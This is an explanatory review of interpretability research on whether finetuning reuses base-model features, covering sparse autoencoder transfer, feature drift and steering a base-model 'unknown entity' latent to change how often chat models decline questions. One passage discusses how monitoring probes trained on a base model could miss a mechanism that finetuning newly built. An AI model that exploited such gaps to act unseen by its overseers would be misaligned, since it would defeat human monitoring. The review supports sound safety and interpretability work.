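# Whether finetuning reuses existing mechanisms: base-model features that control chat-model behaviour

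## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Developers build an AI assistant in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the same network further on far less material, chosen to shape its behaviour. All such later training is called finetuning. It produces a chat model, which answers users as an assistant, or a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

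A popular view is that finetuning changes rather little inside the network, because pretraining has already produced most of the signals and machinery a chat model uses, and finetuning mostly puts them to new use. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Do I Know This Entity?* that chat finetuning "has repurposed this existing mechanism", referring to a signal in the base model for names the model has no facts about. "Repurposed" can mean several things, though, and an experiment can support one of them without settling the others.

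### From base model to chat model

A base model that is asked a question may repeat it, add more questions or answer incoherently, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues noted in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). The usual first remedy is imitation finetuning, also called supervised finetuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses to prompts. Reinforcement learning commonly follows. In its classic form, people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model is trained further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

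Recent recipes have more stages. Tulu-3 starts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model and first goes through imitation finetuning on 939,000 examples. It then goes through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers with no separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The developers published a checkpoint after each stage, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses these checkpoints to study what each stage changed.

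Reasoning models can also come from reinforcement learning, but small ones more often come from distillation, which is imitation finetuning on responses written by a stronger model. DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models by finetuning on 800,000 such samples, with no reinforcement learning stage (Tsatsos, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026).

Chat models also take input in a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Most base models handle these markers poorly, so a difference found when comparing the two models may come from either their weights or the format of the prompt.

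### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The hypothesis about internals follows an earlier one about behaviour alone, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, the finetuning that makes an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers finetuned a LLaMa base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, three quarters of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange, and used no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained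 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, 65% of the time. The model could also hold a conversation over several turns, though none of the 1,000 examples contained one.

Lin and colleagues got base models to behave like assistants without finetuning. They first took answers by Llama-2-7b-chat and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly openers, connectives and words of caution, such as "However" and "sorry". The researchers then wrote URIAL, a prompt with a general instruction and three fixed example exchanges in an assistant's style. On a test set of 1,000 instructions, strong base models given this prompt matched or beat their finetuned counterparts.

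The token counts somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis. At each position, the base model is given the chat model's answer up to that point, so once an answer has opened with an apology, the base model can continue the refusal without any finetuning. A single changed token near the start can therefore determine the rest of the answer. Lin and colleagues found that the differences are concentrated in the early positions.

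Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" and objected that tests of chat quality mostly reward style. They finetuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and got 14.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With 1,000 maths examples instead, the same base model reached 46.5%. On the GSM8K problems, an AI judge using LIMA's grading prompt still preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

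Part of this quarrel was about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both with a length. Give a program $P$ access to a pretrained model's weights $\theta$. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$ is then the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

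$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, a small set of changes to the weights, or compressed training examples with the code that trains on them. LIMA and URIAL are then two ways to write a short program, and the hypothesis is that $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small for many tasks that would need a very long program without the model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper bound. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested. Reaching a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and finetuned models reached that same level with far shorter programs. Measured this way, the LIMA result and the maths result no longer conflict, because a little information can improve performance a lot while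 the last improvements require much more.

A kilobyte of finetuning could still switch on an existing mechanism or install a small new one. The rise from 14.7% to 46.5% could likewise come from a new mechanism or from an existing one that training made more reliable. Telling these apart requires looking at the activations, the numbers the network computes while it runs.

### Directions, dictionaries and interventions

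A transformer, the type of network behind these models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a channel that layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each token position.

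Models appear to represent many properties of a text as directions in this space. For example, one direction might represent a plural subject, and the further the vector extends along it, the more strongly that property is present. A feature is a property that the model represents in this way. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version of this idea, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. The weak version has good support, but counterexamples refute the strong one for some models. They add that no satisfying formal definition of a feature exists. Counts of "new" features therefore need to be read with caution.

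The simplest way to find a direction is to take the mean activation over texts that have the property and subtract the mean over texts that lack it, which gives the difference-of-means direction. A linear probe finds a direction by fitting a classifier. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation vector $x$, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ learned from labelled examples, and predicts the property when this score is above zero. Only the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ affects the score. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it.

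Both methods need someone to choose the property in advance and to collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the advantage as one of cost, since a single training run yields millions of candidate features. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. The dictionary can be much larger than the number of dimensions because, on the hypothesis known as superposition, models pack in more features than they have dimensions and get away with it as long as few are active at once. In the version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use, the equations are

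$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ scores every dictionary entry for the activation $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{dec}$ adds up the directions of the remaining entries, each weighted by its score. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries with $k = 100$, which for Llama-3.1-8B means sixteen entries per dimension. Other designs replace TopK with a threshold or a penalty on the number of active entries.

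Each entry is a latent, the SAE's estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be poor. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the theorems guaranteeing recovery of the true dictionary assume that features are spread out across the data, but in real networks they occur together. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Replacing the model's own activations with the dictionary's reconstructions degraded it to the level of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. They also note that the latents depend on the training text. SAEs trained on pretraining data generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data have one. So if a latent is missing from a base-model dictionary, that is weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature. A crosscoder compares two or more models directly by learning one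 dictionary for all of them, which shows which latents they share.

Finding a direction is a correlational result. To test whether it does anything, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. For an SAE latent, this amounts to raising or lowering its activation by hand. In ablation, the researcher instead removes the component of $x$ along $d$ and observes which behaviour disappears.

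Patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Gupta and colleagues study models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then switch to a wrong option when the user adds "I think the answer is B." In the run with the hint, they replace the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) with that head's output from the run without the hint. If the correct answer comes back, the head was carrying the hint's influence. A set of components that together carry out a task is called a circuit. A base model and its finetuned successor normally share an architecture, so researchers can also patch from one into the other.

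*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes two points that matter for the evidence on reuse: accurate reconstruction alone does not establish a mechanism, and an intervention supports a causal claim only for the kind of inputs it was tested on.

### Five claims

"Finetuning reuses what the base model has" can stand for any of these:

1. The two models share a feature. The same direction represents the same property in both.
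2. The feature can control the chat model. Adding or removing the direction changes the chat model's behaviour.
3. Finetuning gave the feature a new effect or a new trigger. This is repurposing in the strict sense.
4. Finetuning strengthened a circuit that already did the same job in the base model.
5. Finetuning built something new, a direction or circuit with no counterpart in the base model. This is the rival of the other four, at least for any single mechanism.

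To show that finetuning repurposed a base-model direction, that is, gave it a new role, an experimenter has to steer both models with it and find that it changes the chat model's behaviour but does something else, or nothing, in the base model. Steering the chat model alone can show that the direction controls its behaviour, but the same change would appear if the direction had played that role before finetuning.

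Old and new features can also coexist in one network. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a very small type of network, that finetuning can add a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the pretrained features intact. The number of examples needed grows only linearly with the dimension of the problem. This rules out the argument that a small finetuning set can only rearrange existing features, but the proof does not establish how often new features are added this way in large language models.

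### A toy model

Suppose that a model declines to answer a question about a person whenever its refusal score is above zero, and that the score is

$$r = w\,a - 2$$

where $a$ is the activity of one direction and $w$ is the weight with which later layers turn that activity into a refusal. The weight is the direction's readout, the way later computation turns a represented property into an answer. All the numbers here are invented.

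Suppose the direction represents "name not recognised", with $a = 3$ for a made-up footballer and $a = 0$ for a famous one. The base model has this direction because it helps predict text (an unfamiliar name often comes with an explanation of who the person is), but its weight on refusal is zero. The score for the made-up footballer is $0 \times 3 - 2 = -2$, so the model invents a biography. Finetuning raises the weight to 1.5. The direction and its activity are unchanged, but the score is now $1.5 \times 3 - 2 = 2.5$, so the model declines to answer.

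In another case, the base model has no direction that separates made-up names from famous ones. Finetuning creates one, with activity 3 on made-up names, and connects it to refusal with weight 1.5. The scores before and after are again −2 and 2.5, so a user could not tell the two cases apart.

The table adds two more. In the "new trigger" row, the direction represents declining to answer. The base model already connects it with refusal, but unfamiliar names activate it only after finetuning. The last column gives the base model's score for a famous player after steering along the direction with $\alpha = 6$. Without steering, that score is −2.

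| What finetuning did | Activity on a made-up name, base → chat | Weight on refusal, base → chat | Score on a made-up name, base → chat | Base model, famous name, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New effect | 3 → 3 | 0 → 1.5 | −2 → 2.5 | −2 (answers) |
| New trigger | 0 → 3 | 1.5 → 1.5 | −2 → 2.5 | 7 (declines) |
| Stronger circuit | 3 → 3 | 0.5 → 1.5 | −0.5 → 2.5 | 1 (declines) |
| New direction | 0 → 3 | 0 → 1.5 | −2 → 2.5 | −2 (answers) |

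Steering the chat model gives a score of 7 in every row, so it can't be used to tell the rows apart. Steering the base model separates the rows in which refusal already depended on the direction from those in which it did not. Measuring the activity on made-up names separates the rest.

In real experiments, a large enough $\alpha$ disrupts any model, so steering results should be compared with those from random directions of the same size. Finetuning can also raise a weight and change a trigger at the same time. A base model may fail to decline a request only because its prompt doesn't look like a conversation, even if its weights would allow it to decline.

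### What depends on the answer

Suppose an auditor has trained a probe on a base model to detect harmful requests, and the developer then releases a chat model and a reasoning model built from that base model. Retraining the probe for each release means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe again. The auditor can skip this work and reuse the original probe if each successor represents harmfulness similarly enough to the base model, which Tsatsos calls the "preserved-representation assumption". In the four model families that Tsatsos tested, base-trained probes lost little or no accuracy on the successors.

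A probe of this kind requires only that the base and chat models share a feature, while a tool that steers the model also requires that the feature control the chat model's behaviour. A mechanism that finetuning built from nothing is a problem for both, because a probe or dictionary made on the base model was never fitted to it. The tool's readings could look normal while the new mechanism drove the behaviour.

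## Whether features found in the base model still describe the chat model

The weakest of the five claims is that the base and chat models share features. Researchers can test this for thousands of directions at once with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They train the SAE on the base model's activations (a base SAE), then measure how well it reconstructs the chat model's activations. If finetuning had replaced most of the features, the reconstruction should be poor.

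### Splicing one model's dictionary into the other

One score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. If the activations have a total squared spread of 100 and the reconstruction has a total squared error of 20, the unexplained variance is 0.20 and the explained variance is 80%. An SAE that always guessed the mean would have an unexplained variance of 1, and a very bad SAE can have one far above 1.

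The other score measures how much the error worsens the model's predictions. The experimenter replaces $x$ with the SAE's $\hat{x}$ at one layer, runs the later layers as usual, and records how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.10 means the typical probability of the correct token has dropped by about 10%.

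The first tests of this kind on chat models date from 2024. The experimenters took three pairs of base and chat models and trained an SAE on a middle layer of each model, using the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. They then spliced both SAEs into the chat model. These are the results on text from the Pile:

| Chat model | Loss without SAE | Loss with chat SAE | Loss with base SAE | Variance explained, chat SAE | Variance explained, base SAE |
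|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B IT | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the base model's SAE raises the chat model's loss barely more than the chat model's own SAE does. But it uses 126 latents per token, compared with 101, and explains less of the variance.

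Oddly, in the Qwen row, the base SAE explains much less variance than the chat SAE but raises the loss less. The choice of text may explain this. The Qwen chat model has a higher loss on the Pile than its base model (2.99 against 2.29), so a dictionary that drops some of what finetuning added might help it predict this text. On the user portion of a set of instruction prompts, splicing in the base SAE lowered the Qwen chat model's loss from 4.20 to 3.69. A small rise in loss on text like this is therefore weak evidence that the SAE preserved chat-specific information.

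A fairer test uses the chat model's own responses. On its responses to about 50 instructions, Mistral's loss rose from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base SAE and to 0.46 with the chat SAE. The base SAE again did nearly as well as the chat SAE, but both roughly tripled the loss, and neither had been trained on conversations.

The base SAE clearly fails to transfer on Gemma v1 2B. It raised the loss to 10.12, compared with 12.45 from deleting the layer's activations altogether, and its squared error was about sixteen times the variance of the activations. The weights of this base and chat model differ unusually much, which is consistent with the failure, though this doesn't explain why they moved so far. The failure shows that an SAE does not reconstruct just any activations it receives, so good transfer on the other pairs is a real finding about those pairs.

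Even there, the SAEs failed on a few extremely long activation vectors, mostly at the beginning-of-text marker and at newlines. The table excludes these vectors, which made up about 0.2% of positions in Mistral. Including them raises the base SAE's mean squared error on the Mistral chat model from 1,327 to 724,350. The experimenters fixed this by training the base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With the long vectors included, it then explained 65.4% of the variance and gave a loss of 1.81.

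At least one large release has since adopted low-compute repair as standard practice. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) start the SAEs for Gemma 3's chat models from the corresponding base SAEs and finetune them on the chat models' own responses. They cite earlier results that this transfer typically does not require replacing a large fraction of the latents. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relies on direct transfer, applying an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the GPT-4o base model, to conversations in finetuned versions of the model.

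### Other finetunes and deeper layers

A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, covers two models finetuned for purposes other than chat, Mistral-7B on mathematics problems and Gemma v1 2B on Python code. For Mistral, splicing in the base model's SAE raised the loss by 0.15 in the base model and 0.16 in the mathematics model, while the SAE explained 68% of the variance in the base model and 58% in the mathematics model. For Gemma, splicing in the base model's SAE raised the loss by 0.51 in the base model and 4.21 in the Python model.

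The Gemma result provides little evidence about the effect of learning to code, because the Python model came from the Gemma chat model, for which transfer had already failed. The Mistral experiment tested both models only on the SAE's original training text, so it does not show whether the SAE still works when the mathematics model is doing mathematics.

They also looked at single latents, because an average can hide how individual latents behave. For up to 1,000 latents, they measured the correlation between each latent's token-by-token activity in the two models. The mean correlation was 0.958 for Mistral, so most latents were active in the same places before and after finetuning. For Gemma it was 0.39, though about a tenth of the latents still scored above 0.8. Some features may survive even where the dictionary as a whole no longer works, but the researchers warned that this tenth could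 be noise.

SAEs transfer much better between the later Gemma 2 base and chat models. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, spliced a base SAE into both versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that it added 0.8631 to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's. The difference, about 0.02, is much smaller than either increase.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, tested base SAEs on 1,024 responses by the Gemma 2 9B chat model. The base SAEs did almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat model when measured by loss, but less well when measured by unexplained variance. The researchers speculated that finetuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token, so missing them would increase the unexplained variance but barely affect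 the loss. But a dictionary that simply hadn't been fitted to chat text would produce the same pattern. The chat SAEs were also an imperfect comparison, because they were trained on pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers, with no real conversations.

How well base-model features describe the finetuned model also depends on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of left to right. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, SAEs from the base model and from the finetuned model behaved almost identically when spliced into the finetuned model. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE did clearly worse, especially on the model's own responses. It is unclear whether ordinary chat models show the same drop near the output, because most tests on them used earlier layers.

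### Separating the text from the model

When a base SAE does badly on a chat model in conversation, both the model and the text differ from those it was trained on. Galichin and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by making one at a time, in six pairs of models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). For each pair, they trained base SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the network's depth, on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining dataset. Their chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

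They first ran the base model on SlimPajama, then on conversations, and then ran the chat model on the same conversations. Switching from SlimPajama to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%. (The paper does not state whether these are percentage points or relative increases.) So most of the increase came from giving the dictionary unfamiliar text rather than from finetuning.

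Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models using conversations, and the base SAEs did about 9% worse than these chat SAEs. The chat SAEs had both the right model and conversational training data, so the 9% doesn't measure how much of the chat model is new. A better comparison would use an SAE trained on the base model's activations over the same conversations. If that SAE closed most of the gap on the chat model, the missing features would be features of conversation that the base model already had.

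The 2–3% step is the most informative number here about shared features, because the text stays fixed. The step is small, but it is an average over all tokens at layers no deeper than about three quarters of the way through the model. It may not reflect a break near the output, like the one in Dream-7B, or a large change confined to a few tokens.

### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

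The 2024 experimenters attributed transfer to the similarity between the two models' activations. If the chat model's activations are nearly the same as the base model's, any dictionary that fits one will fit the other, so its success is not special evidence about features. Galichin and colleagues thought this explanation incomplete. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Across the models, the filter kept a median of 13.0% of tokens at early layers, 17.1% at middle layers and 12.7% at late layers.

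On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio divides the SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{chat}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\, x_{base})}$$

The ratio is the mean squared error (MSE) between the reconstruction and the chat activation, divided by the MSE between the base and chat activations. If these are 20 and 40, the ratio is 20/40 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The measured ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

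This shows that the base dictionary captures part of what finetuning changed, but how much is uncertain. With a ratio of 0.5, the missing 20 could be the ordinary error that the SAE makes on every activation, in which case the dictionary covers the whole change. It could also be a new component of the chat activation that the dictionary cannot express, in which case half of the change is new. (This assumes that the missing component is orthogonal to the rest of the error, so that squared sizes add up.) The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the share of the change that the dictionary misses, and with a limit of 30–70%, the true share could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

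Measuring the SAE's error on the *base* activation at the same tokens would narrow this down. If that error is also 20, there is no sign of anything new. If it is 5, as much as 15 of the 40 could lie outside the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues do not report this base error for the filtered tokens.

The filter also pushes the ratio down. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $c$ have a squared distance of $2(1-c)$ times their squared length. Suppose an SAE's squared error is always 0.2 times the squared length, in either model. At $c = 0.8$ the ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and at $c = 0.95$ it is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Keeping only tokens with cosine similarity below 0.9 removes the cases where the ratio would have been above 1, so a ratio below 1 is easy to get.

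The intersection ratio compares which latents are active. It divides the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{base} \cap f_{chat}|}{|f_{base} \cup f_{chat}|}$$

If 100 latents are active in each model and 30 of them are shared, another 70 are active only in the base model and 70 only in the chat model. The ratio of shared latents to all active latents is then 30/170, or about 0.18. The values found ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to between about 18 and 67 shared latents when each model has 100 active.

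Galichin and colleagues reasoned that a low ratio means either that the SAE represents the chat activations poorly or that finetuning has changed which features are active. The SAE reconstructs chat activations well, so they concluded that finetuning had changed which features are active, which they called feature drift.

A third possibility is that the set of active latents is unstable anyway. A latent with a score of 0.51 may make the TopK cut while one with 0.50 does not, and a slight change in the activation can swap them. The swap hardly affects the reconstruction, but it counts in full towards the ratio. Near-duplicate latents make this worse. Lieberum and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several specialised latents in a larger one. If activity moves from one of these to another, it looks like a change of feature even if the property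 represented has barely changed.

So the intersection ratio needs a baseline. Chance overlap is too low to be a useful one, since two random sets of 100 latents out of 65,536 would share 0.15 latents on average. A better baseline is a change of the same size that is unrelated to chat training. One could add random noise to the base activation, as large as the difference between the two models' activations, and count how many latents stay active. If the ratio also fell to 0.1–0.5 in this test, the low values would reflect the distance between the activations and would not show what finetuning did. The appendix with the full results for both ratios covers token sampling and activation scaling but contains no such baseline. Feature drift may well be real, but the intersection ratio alone is poor evidence for it.

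The high correlations for Mistral's mathematics model are compatible with these low ratios. The correlations cover all tokens, whereas Galichin and colleagues looked only at the roughly one token in seven where the models differ most. They also studied different models.

### Rebuilding an activation and using a feature

If finetuning created a new direction, a base SAE could still reconstruct it fairly well by combining old ones, because its dictionary has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. The latents in that combination would become active in places where they had never been active before, which an observer would call drift. But if later layers respond to the new direction as a unit, the old latents only describe it, and the chat model does not use them separately.

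Splicing is a better test than variance here because the chat model has to run on the reconstruction. But it still averages over tokens, and only a few tokens show the behaviour that makes a model an assistant. If a dictionary loses the feature behind a refusal, and this raises the loss by 5 at one token in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.005, a quarter of the gap between the two SAEs on Mistral. Lin and colleagues found that chat and base models disagree mostly in the opening tokens of an answer, so this problem could arise in practice. Testing whether the chat model uses a particular latent requires intervening on it, as Galichin and colleagues did in a case study on refusal.

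New features could also be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Even if the SAE leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained in both models, the unexplained part may differ between them. In the chat model, it could contain a few new directions that barely change the total unexplained variance. Crosscoders are a more direct way to look for such directions.

Two SAEs may score equally well and still have different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". If finetuning a base SAE on a chat model restores its old scores, its latents may still have changed meaning. In the 2024 experiments, nobody compared how interpretable the latents were before and after finetuning.

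Two models can also share features when neither was finetuned from the other. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAE weights between language models of different sizes using an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. They found that small and large models learn highly similar representation spaces. If separate models represent text in similar ways, a chat model could share most of its features with its base model just because both process language. But a base model and its finetuned version have more in common than that, since the SAE dictionary transfers between them without any map, as one would expect if finetuning started from the base model's weights and did not move them far.

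### Base models that have already seen conversations

The Qwen2.5 models differed from the others in Galichin and colleagues' tests in that their base SAEs lost very little in any setting. The researchers attribute this to the substantial amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining, which meant the base models had to change less to become chat models.

If pretraining data already includes conversations with assistants, good transfer is weaker evidence that finetuning adds few features. The base model may have learned chat-specific features before the stage that developers call finetuning began. Both models would then share those features, so the features would transfer well even if training on conversations had created them.

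The explanation is plausible but untested. It accounts for the small difference between the base and chat models, but it is less clear why the dictionary should reconstruct conversations well, since it was trained on SlimPajama like all the others. The base SAE transferred much less well in the older Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where it explained 59.2% of the variance against 76.1% for the chat SAE, though differences in the SAEs and the test text could account for the weaker transfer.

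A cleaner experiment would be to pretrain two base models that differ only in whether their training text contains conversations with assistants, give both the same finetuning, and compare how well each base model's dictionary transfers to its finetuned version. With released models, the objection applies most strongly to features related to being an assistant, and much less to a feature such as a plural subject, which a model would learn from any large collection of text.

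## A base-model feature that makes a chat model decline to answer

A feature that the base and chat models share may have no effect on the chat model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues tested this for the signal that separates names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They found the signal in the base versions of Gemma 2 and used it to change how often the chat versions declined to answer. They took this as a sign that finetuning had repurposed the signal. Later researchers have replicated the main effect, but their other results make that conclusion less certain.

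### Sorting names by what the model knows

The researchers first needed many names, each labelled by whether the model could recall anything about it. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They also collected several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They then gave the base model sentences to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked its completions against the database.

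The researchers labelled a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer, which removes many lucky guesses. For example, a model that has never seen a song may still guess that its genre is pop. Some labels will still be wrong, because a model can guess right twice or know facts that the database doesn't list. The researchers accepted this because they only needed the labels to separate known from unknown names reasonably well.

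### A latent for players, films, cities and songs

They then recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token of each name. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, whose developers had trained them on the base models' activations over pretraining text. For each latent $j$, a separation score compares how often it is active on the two groups:

$$s_j^{unknown} = f_j^{unknown} - f_j^{known}$$

Here $f_j^{unknown}$ is the fraction of unknown names on which the latent is active, and $f_j^{known}$ is the same fraction for known names. The score for finding latents that mark known names is $f_j^{known} - f_j^{unknown}$.

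A latent that separates unknown players from known ones may not do the same for cities, so the researchers calculated a separate score for each of the four types and ranked latents by their lowest score. For example, a hypothetical latent A that is active on 85% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.80 for players.

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
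| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Latent B is better on three of the four types, but latent A ranks higher because it works for all four. The researchers also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, since such a latent would not be specific to names.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the search picked a known-entity latent at layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent at layer 15. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

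The researchers ran two checks on whether the latents track recognition. One used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers had found a similar pair of latents, the figures were 76% and 13.4%.

The other check tested whether the latents only track how predictable a token is, since a famous name is easier to complete than an obscure one. On web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the current token was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. The researchers call these correlations negligible. But the latents are active on only about 0.5% of tokens, so even a difference of one standard deviation in token probability between active and inactive tokens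 would produce a correlation of only about 0.07 (treating each latent as on or off). The known-entity latent may therefore be substantially related to predictability. The evidence against a link to predictability is stronger for the unknown-entity latent, which matters more for declining.

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* also found the signal outside Gemma, in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.814, and a linear probe scored 0.887, with overlapping confidence intervals. AUROC here is the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one known and one unknown name, so guessing scores 0.5.

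### Adding and removing the direction in the chat model

In their main test, Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names. They counted a response as declining to answer if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. They steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn.

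The unmodified model declined some of the questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them, for every type of name. Adding the known-entity direction instead made it decline slightly fewer than the unmodified model did. For comparison, the researchers steered with ten random latents from the same layer at the same strength.

The chat model declines a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but steering it with the known-entity direction makes it invent an answer. Steering it with the unknown-entity direction makes it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

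To remove the direction $d$, the researchers edited the weights. From every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that points along $d$:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this, no component of the model can write anything along $d$. The edited model declined much less often.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama chat model already declined most questions about unknown names, so the researchers also asked it about known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline more often, and removing that direction made it decline less often. But adding the known-entity direction did not make it decline less often.

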